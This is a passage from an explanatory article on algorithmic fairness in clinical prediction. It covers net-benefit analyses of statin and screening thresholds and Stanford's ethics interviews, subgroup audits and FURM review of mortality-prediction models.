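Here n is the number of patients, TP the number treated who would have had the outcome, FP the number treated who would not, and t the threshold. The last term converts the threshold into a ratio of harm to benefit. A doctor who starts treating at 7.5% is judging that benefit and harm balance when 75 patients in 1,000 will have a heart attack and 925 will not. The harm of one unnecessary treatment is then 75/925, or 0.081, of the benefit of one correct treatment, so about 12 unnecessary treatments cancel out a correct one.

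Suppose a calibrated model gives every patient a heart attack risk of either 5% or 15%. Groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, with 200 at 15% in A and 600 at 15% in B. With a treatment threshold of 7.5%, doctors treat only the patients at 15%. Group A will have 70 heart attacks, 30 of them among treated patients, so its true positive rate is 43%. Group B will have 110, 90 of them among treated patients, for a rate of 82%.

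By the standard of equal opportunity this model is badly unfair to A. One way to equalize the rates is to leave about 286 of B's high-risk patients untreated:

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after equalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 200 | 600 | 314 |
| True positive rate | 43% | 82% | 43% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 57% | 30% |
| Net benefit | 0.016 | 0.049 | 0.025 |

B loses about half its net benefit and A gains nothing. About 43 of the 286 untreated patients will have a heart attack. If statins cut risk by 27.5%, the figure Pfohl's group later used, treatment would prevent about 12 of those. The false positive rates still differ, so the change does not even achieve equalized odds.

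Raising A's rate to 82% is no better. Doctors would have to treat about 545 of A's patients with a 5% risk. Treatment's expected harm exceeds its expected benefit for these patients, so A's net benefit would fall from 0.016 to 0.0015.

Doctors can act only on risk, because nobody knows in advance who will have a heart attack. In the example, they already treat everyone at the same risk in the same way. Equal opportunity is appealing because two people who will both have heart attacks seem to have an equal claim to a statin, but doctors would need to know who those people are to act on that claim.

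Real data show the same pattern. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used a US health survey to model diabetes screening, assuming that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. At that threshold, the model missed 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes. Equalizing the two rates at 0.7% meant lowering the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients. This would screen some White patients whose risk was too low to justify it and leave out some Asian patients whose risk was high enough.

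### Ordinary training was hard to beat

In their 2022 paper *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues tested the argument on insurance claims from 2007 to 2019. They estimated ten-year risk for people aged 40 to 75 who had no heart disease and had never taken a statin. Many people leave an insurer within ten years, so the team gave extra weight to patients with complete follow-up who resembled those who had left.

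The baseline was a model trained in the ordinary way on everyone together. The team compared it with a separate model for each group, with penalties for unequal accuracy, and with a method that puts more weight on whichever group the model currently serves worst. In another experiment, they penalized violations of equalized odds. They judged all the models at thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, using a version of net benefit adapted to statins. This version assumes that a statin removes the same fraction of risk, r, from everyone. It equals standard net benefit multiplied by r(1 − t), where t is the threshold, so at a given threshold both versions rank models in the same order.

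No method consistently beat ordinary training. A few gave some groups slightly more net benefit, but only because their estimates happened to be better calibrated near the treatment threshold. Adjusting the threshold is an easier way to get that gain. For example, if doctors want to treat patients whose risk is at least 7.5%, and 7.5% of the patients a model scores at 10% go on to have an event, they can treat from a score of 10%. After the team corrected every model's threshold this way, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training.

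As λ rose, the equalized-odds penalty shrank the gaps in error rates toward zero. The predictions also bunched around the average risk, so the model overestimated risk for healthier patients and underestimated it for sicker ones, and net benefit fell in every group. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit, but the gaps in error rates returned and were at least as large as under ordinary training.

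Ordinary training does not guarantee good calibration, however. The baseline model somewhat overestimated risk in every group, and adding a very light equalized-odds penalty improved its calibration. The authors advised looking for the best-fitting, calibrated model for each group, then choosing the threshold based on the benefits and harms of treatment.

The 2026 statin guideline shows on a large scale why the threshold has to suit the model. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines*, found a median risk of 6.0% under the old equations and 2.5% under PREVENT. Keeping the 7.5% threshold would have reduced the number of adults advised to start a statin by about 10.4 million. Lowering it to 5% offset about 7.4 million of that reduction.

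PREVENT also leaves out race, which the old equations included. At the 5% threshold, the share of Black adults taking or advised to take a statin fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for White adults. This difference does not show whether the new equations are unfair. If PREVENT is calibrated for Black adults, doctors will advise fewer of them to start a drug they do not need. If it underestimates their risk, doctors who follow the guideline will withhold treatment from a group that already has higher cardiovascular mortality and receives fewer statins than the guidelines advise.

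### When the argument fails

Pfohl and colleagues state that their conclusion assumes, among other things, that errors in the recorded outcome do not differ between groups. They did differ in the program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used cost as a proxy for illness. Net benefit calculated from such records would not reveal the problem. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) suggests that when outcome labels may encode unequal care, measures that ignore the labels, such as demographic parity, are more appropriate. But even a perfect model fails these measures if the disease is more common in one group. Pfohl and colleagues preferred to find out how the error arose and choose a better outcome.

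The argument also depends on patients at equal risk benefiting equally from treatment. If a drug works less well in one group, or people in that group mind the side effects more, the risk threshold for treating them should be higher.

Calibration by itself is also a weak guarantee. Suppose a developer had no useful information about group A and gave all 1,000 of its patients the group's average risk of 7%. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but it is below the 7.5% treatment threshold, so doctors would treat nobody and A's net benefit would fall from 0.016 to zero. The true positive rate would also fall to zero, which a comparison of error rates would reveal. The readmission model at Stanford had a milder version of this problem. Its calibration errors were small for every group, but it was much worse at ranking Black patients by risk. So a gap in error rates is worth investigating even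 if forcing the rates to be equal is a mistake, and the remedy is usually to get better information about the group.

Finally, the argument assumes that everyone above the threshold can get the treatment. That is realistic for statins, which are plentiful, but not for intensive care beds or specialist nurses. When these are limited, treating one patient means turning away another, and calculating total benefit cannot settle who should come first.

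### Measuring who benefits

Ordinary net benefit is also a poor way to compare groups. A policy of treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it does the most damage where the disease is most common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, corrected this by adding the share of people who would stay healthy anyway:

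subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + r × NB,

where π is the share of the group who would have the outcome without treatment, and r is the fraction of that risk treatment removes.

In the statin example with r at 27.5%, equal opportunity looks even worse by this measure. With no treatment, A scores 0.930 and B 0.890, a gap of 0.040. Treating everyone above 7.5% narrows the gap to 0.031. The supposedly fairer policy equalizes the true positive rates by withholding treatment from B, which was the sicker group from the start, and widens the gap again to 0.037.

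Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried the measure on models built from UK Biobank, a large British health study. A diabetes model that included ethnicity helped every ethnic group and narrowed the gap between White and Asian participants by the equivalent of 48 healthy people per 10,000. Choosing 5% of people at random for the prevention program also narrowed the gap, by 25 per 10,000, but only by harming both groups, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that a policy is better.

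In their lung cancer model, when only 3% of people could be scanned, the choice of thresholds changed the total benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000 but changed the benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2. In that case, a health service could give priority to its poorest patients with very little loss of total benefit.

Few researchers measure fairness by clinical usefulness. Matos and colleagues found 63 fairness metrics in the literature on clinical prediction, and only one, subgroup net benefit, measured it.

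In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) object that net benefit cannot represent preferences such as an aversion to risk. They built a full decision tree for UTICalc, a calculator that helps doctors decide which feverish infants and toddlers need a catheter to test for a urinary infection. Its developers had replaced race with two other inputs, and the new version came closer to equal opportunity. The expected value of the resulting decisions barely changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in that value between Black and other children shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but this could easily be due to chance. The study compared about 290 children and based its values on what insurers and patients pay, so it cannot rule out a real improvement, but it does show that a model can move clearly closer to equal opportunity without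 clearly benefiting patients.

If net benefit is the goal, developers could also train for it directly. But net benefit changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold, so small adjustments to a model usually have no effect on it, and training can't tell which adjustments help. Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*, replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve. On the Framingham heart data, this gave no consistent improvement over ordinary training. Across 44 other datasets, simple logistic regression improved slightly, possibly by chance, and more flexible models did not improve. The team did not compare groups of patients, but the result fits Pfohl's finding that changing the training objective is rarely the best way to improve decisions.

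## How can a hospital check a model for fairness and ethical problems?

The 2018 article called for holding medical algorithms to doctors' ethical standards but did not specify who would check them or how. Shah, now chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, and his colleagues there have since tried several methods, most of them on programs that predict death. Stanford uses these predictions to find seriously ill patients who might benefit from advance care planning, a conversation about what the patient values and which treatments they would want. In spring 2020, only 10 of 358 patients in two Stanford cancer clinics had such a conversation on record, according to Stanford Medicine's *Use of Machine Learning, EHR Design and Reporting* (2023), an award submission that lists Shah as a project lead.

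### What the models predict and who sees the result

Stanford's hospital model estimates each admitted patient's risk of dying within about a year, and updates the estimate daily. If the risk is above 25%, a flag appears in the patient list that doctors, nurses and therapists share. Li, Smith and colleagues (2022) report in *Using AI to Empower Collaborative Team Workflows* that 60% of the patients the model flagged in a test on past records died within 12 months. Between July 2020 and January 2022, the model flagged 2,627 of 11,881 hospital stays in general medicine.

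The design somewhat separates the prediction from treatment decisions. Staff see only the flag, not a probability such as a 70% risk of death, partly because the team had not optimized the model for calibration. The flag is meant to prompt a conversation. An occupational therapist can begin it by asking about the patient's goals, but only physicians discuss prognosis. The team aimed for a recorded conversation in 10% of flagged stays, since staff had limited time and not every flagged patient was a suitable candidate.

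The cancer clinics had less protection. A different model sorted their patients with metastatic cancer by predicted survival, such as 0–6 or 6–12 months, and doctors received the results in a weekly email. Stanford taught the doctors about the model's limitations and advised them not to base treatment decisions on it. But a doctor who has read "0–6 months" may still hesitate to offer another round of chemotherapy, which could help make the prediction come true.

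Death is also a proxy outcome here, standing in for the need for palliative care. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in end-of-life care, includes questions about who is accountable for a false alarm and whether this proxy is acceptable. Someone with early dementia, for example, may live for years but need to discuss their care soon, while they can still take part.

Stanford Medicine goes too far when it argues in its submission that the technology promotes equity because it predicts survival "without social, political, economic, and cultural unconscious bias". Apart from age and sex, the hospital model's 13,189 inputs are tests and procedures that doctors ordered over the past year, and the cancer model reads doctors' notes. If doctors order fewer tests for some patients or write about them differently, those differences enter the models' data.

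### Asking people where they disagree

Cagliero, Deuitch, Shah, Feudtner and Char (2023) interviewed 17 designers, clinicians, administrators and patients to find ethical problems with the mortality predictions. They looked for "values collisions", decisions about the tool on which these groups disagreed for ethical reasons. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) found only nine studies in two years of literature that brought people's values into the design of medical AI, including the 2023 interview study.

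The people interviewed disagreed about five issues: how to introduce the prediction into end-of-life care, who should receive it, how to weigh its benefits against its harms, whether the design team has a fiduciary duty to patients and clinicians, and whether to protect early research from outside pressure such as news coverage. The 2018 article had raised the question of fiduciary duty without settling it.

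Char's slides, *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations*, show which groups opposed each other in some of these disputes. Patients, clinicians and designers disagreed over who gets the prediction. Clinicians and designers disagreed over using it for anything besides advance care planning. Patients and designers disagreed over what to do when the prediction is right but the conversation would be inappropriate.

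One slide quotes an unnamed speaker who was asked whether the model could identify patients with 24 hours or less to live. The hospital could then place them under observation instead of admitting them, and if they died there, "they don't count as a death". The speaker was disgusted, and the slides don't indicate that anyone carried out the idea. But it is almost exactly the gaming of quality scores that the 2018 article warned about, and testing the model's accuracy would not have uncovered it.

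In response, the design team prioritized trying other ways of fitting the prediction into care, making clear that they had evaluated it only for advance care planning, and shielding the research from scrutiny until outcome studies were complete. The first two priorities directly address what clinicians and patients said. The third is harder to defend, because keeping unfinished research out of the news protects the designers at least as much as the patients. Seventeen interviews at one institution also can't show how common these views are.

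Char had already developed a more general method with Michael Abràmoff and Chris Feudtner in 2020. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it follows a model from conception to implementation and sets out evaluation and oversight tasks and key ethical questions for each stage. For example, one question during development is whether the training data leave out some patients, and one during implementation is who may see a prediction. Their paper, *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, calls such a framework valuable and even necessary but "never comprehensive".

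### Auditing two models by group

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), with Shah as senior author, tested whether two models work as well for one group as for another, which interviews cannot show. The models were Stanford's hospital model and the End-of-Life Index, which uses 46 inputs to predict death within a year. The index comes from Epic, the company that makes Stanford's record software.

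Waiting to see who died would have taken a year or more, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within one year (two years in primary care). The team counted a "no" as high risk. This is an unreliable substitute for the real outcome. In 16 earlier studies, doctors using this question had identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who died within a year.

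| Setting and model | Share flagged | True positive rate | Flags doctors agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care, Epic | 9% | 37% | 83% |
| Cancer ward, Epic | 21% | 27% | 88% |
| Cancer ward, Stanford | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| General medicine, Epic | 11% | 20% | 76% |
| General medicine, Stanford | 38% | 69% | 80% |

The comparison's setup favors the Stanford model. The doctors could see its flag while they answered, and one of the two oncologists admitted to checking it occasionally. Epic's threshold on the wards was also higher, at 45% compared with Stanford's 25%, which by itself would lead Epic's model to produce fewer flags.

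Neither model performed differently for men and women. The clearest gap was in Epic's results on the cancer ward, for Hispanic patients whose race was recorded as "Other". The model flagged only 2 of the 22 cases in this group that doctors considered high-risk, and none of the 13 involving men. Doctors rated a similar share of these patients (73%) and of all patients (70%) high-risk, so a difference in how sick the groups were does not explain the gap. Calibration was also worse, with doctors counting 6.9 times as many high-risk cases in this group as the model predicted, compared with 3.0 times overall. Pfohl's group had argued that unequal error rates can be harmless if the risk estimates are right, but here the estimates appear to be off. The doctors may instead have overestimated these patients' risk, which Lu and colleagues thought less likely but could not rule out.

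They also report that the Stanford model missed Hispanic men in general medicine, but that finding is based on only two patients. The published confidence interval runs from 0% to 0% because the team calculated it by resampling the data, and resampling two misses can only produce misses. An exact interval for zero out of two runs from 0% to 84%, which is compatible with almost any true rate. Lu and colleagues recommend that future audits use exact intervals and print the raw counts, so that readers can see how few patients a percentage is based on.

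The race data were poor as well. An earlier study at a Stanford family medicine clinic had found that the race in patients' records often did not match what they reported. The team also could match only 225 of 409 usable answers from general medicine to both a Stanford prediction and the patient's demographic data.

An audit that treats doctors' opinions as the correct answers can also miss bias in those opinions. In general medicine, doctors rated 68% of Asian patients high-risk but only 18% of Hispanic patients with race "Other". Differences in age or illness, which the audit did not adjust for, may explain the gap. But if some of it comes from how doctors see these patients, a model that reproduces their ratings will pass the audit, much as the cost algorithm did well at predicting cost.

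The work took an average of 115 staff hours in each of the three settings, 344 in total, over eight to ten months. Arranging gifts for the doctors who responded took longer than their responses did. Lu and colleagues estimated that a repeat would take about 75 hours per setting. All ten decision makers surveyed said that results by group would affect whether they used a model, but the people who were shown the audit's results were also its co-authors.

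### The FURM assessment

Anyone who wants to use an AI tool at Stanford Health Care must now first put it through an assessment called FURM, for fair, useful and reliable models. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes the assessment. Shah is again the senior author, and Char and Mello are co-authors.

In the first stage, staff assess whether the tool is worth having. They define the problem, simulate how much good the tool could do with the nurses and doctors available, project its finances and examine its ethics. For the ethics review, they interview developers, clinicians, patient representatives and sometimes administrators and technical staff, and look for values collisions, as in the earlier study. The questions cover seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm and patients' autonomy. Under equity,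 for example, reviewers ask whether the training data represent Stanford's patients and whether the tool could raise patients' costs. They then propose changes to the model or to how staff will use it.

In the second stage, staff plan how to test the model on Stanford's own data and who will be responsible for it. In the third, they plan a "silent" trial, in which the model runs but nobody sees its output, and then a live trial. They also decide what to monitor afterward and when to retire the model. A committee of hospital and medical school leaders reads the first-stage reports each month and recommends which projects should continue.

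Callahan and colleagues report the first six assessments:

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Finances | An ethical concern | Advanced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding peripheral artery disease | about 1,400 | Sustainable | Meant to help nonwhite patients and women, but most patients screened would be white | Yes |
| Improving hospital documentation and billing codes | about 35,000 | Sustainable | Could raise patients' bills | Yes |
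| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from existing scans | about 5,800 | Sustainable | Unclear who would act on the scores | No |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | Needs outside money | May favor people who already seek care | No |
| Detecting major heart attacks in the emergency department | about 150 | Needs outside money | Could reduce other patients' access to heart tracings | No |
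| Detecting sepsis acquired in the hospital | about 2,700 | Needs outside money | Never tested in a clinic | No |

Callahan and colleagues write that cost and patient numbers kept some projects from advancing, but they don't explain why the calcium project did not advance. Ethical concerns did not stop the two projects that went ahead, because the leaders accept a project if staff can monitor the concern or fix it by changing how the tool is used. But monitoring may not be possible. According to the report on peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, it is unknown whether enough nonwhite patients and women will be screened to detect a benefit or harm to them. Lu's earlier audit had the same problem.

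FURM is weakest on conflicts of interest, which were central to the 2018 article but are not among the seven principles. The same report notes that a significant part of the hospital's margin would come from testing patients whom the model had flagged by mistake. The hospital would therefore earn money from the model's errors and have less reason to reduce them. The report discusses this under finances, while its summary of ethical considerations covers race and unintended uses of the prediction. The leaders who approve the tool can at least see this figure, whereas doctors using Practice Fusion's software had no such information.

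### Language models

FURM was designed around risk models, and Callahan and colleagues describe only one case involving a language model. When Stanford wanted to use GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages, reviewers skipped the simulation and financial projections and examined only the ethics, so the project could move to a pilot. Char's slides list how to evaluate generative AI as one of the open questions.

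Researchers elsewhere have mostly tested models for accuracy. In a review published in JAMA in 2024, Suhana Bedi, Shah and colleagues examined 519 studies of language models in health care. They found that 95.4% measured accuracy and 15.8% measured fairness, bias or toxicity. Just 5% used data from real patient care. Their search ended in February 2024, so the review doesn't include later work such as the 2026 tests of stigmatizing notes and pain cases.

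Stanford's reviewers are still developing their method. A Stanford group called HEAL-AI now carries out the ethics interviews and recommends changes, according to its *Our Process*. Stanford FSI's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* announces a grant to develop a patient-centered version of the method.

### What federal rules ask for

Hospitals also have a legal reason to check. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. As issued, the rule prohibited health care organizations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability through their use of decision support tools. From May 2025 it also required them to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use any of those traits as an input, and to reduce the risk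 of discrimination from each one.

Both models in Lu's audit use age and sex, so the duty to investigate would cover them. The general ban would also apply to the cost algorithm, but a hospital that searched only for tools with race as an input would have missed it. The rule requires reasonable efforts but does not prescribe an audit like Lu's. Other federal pressure has weakened. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Callahan and colleagues had cited as a reason for work like theirs.

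### Whether the reviews are worth the cost

No one has yet shown that a hospital's review of its models helps patients. Char's slides list as open questions whether anyone acts on the reviews' recommendations and whether the recommendations help patients or hospitals. Stanford can complete only about one FURM stage a month, even with a staff of data scientists, ethicists and financial analysts that most hospitals do not have.

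The expense of an audit looks small compared with that of deploying a model. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $200,000 to build a single model into a hospital's routine. If staff time costs $100 an hour, an audit of 115 hours adds $11,500, or about 6%. A review can also save the whole sum if it shows that the hospital has no use for the model. In interviews about an AI tool for blood clots in the lungs, Char's team found that Stanford had no team dedicated to treating such clots and no clear use for the tool. Shah similarly says in Stanford HAI's *Making AI Work for Health Care* that a model's benefit depends on whether staff have "the time and resources to actually use it". The financial case for review is already fairly good, but the case that it makes care fairer still rests on problems found, with no measured improvement for patients.

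Another weakness is that internal audits may lack objectivity, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. Shah, for example, helped develop the hospital's mortality model and is also an author of the interview study, the audit and FURM. Researchers at Stanford and other academic centers have proposed a national network of laboratories to test medical AI, which would make evaluation more independent and give smaller hospitals a place to have models tested. Such a laboratory could pool data from enough patients to determine whether a model misses Hispanic men. But its staff would be much less likely to hear that someone at a particular hospital wants to use the model to keep deaths out of the statistics.
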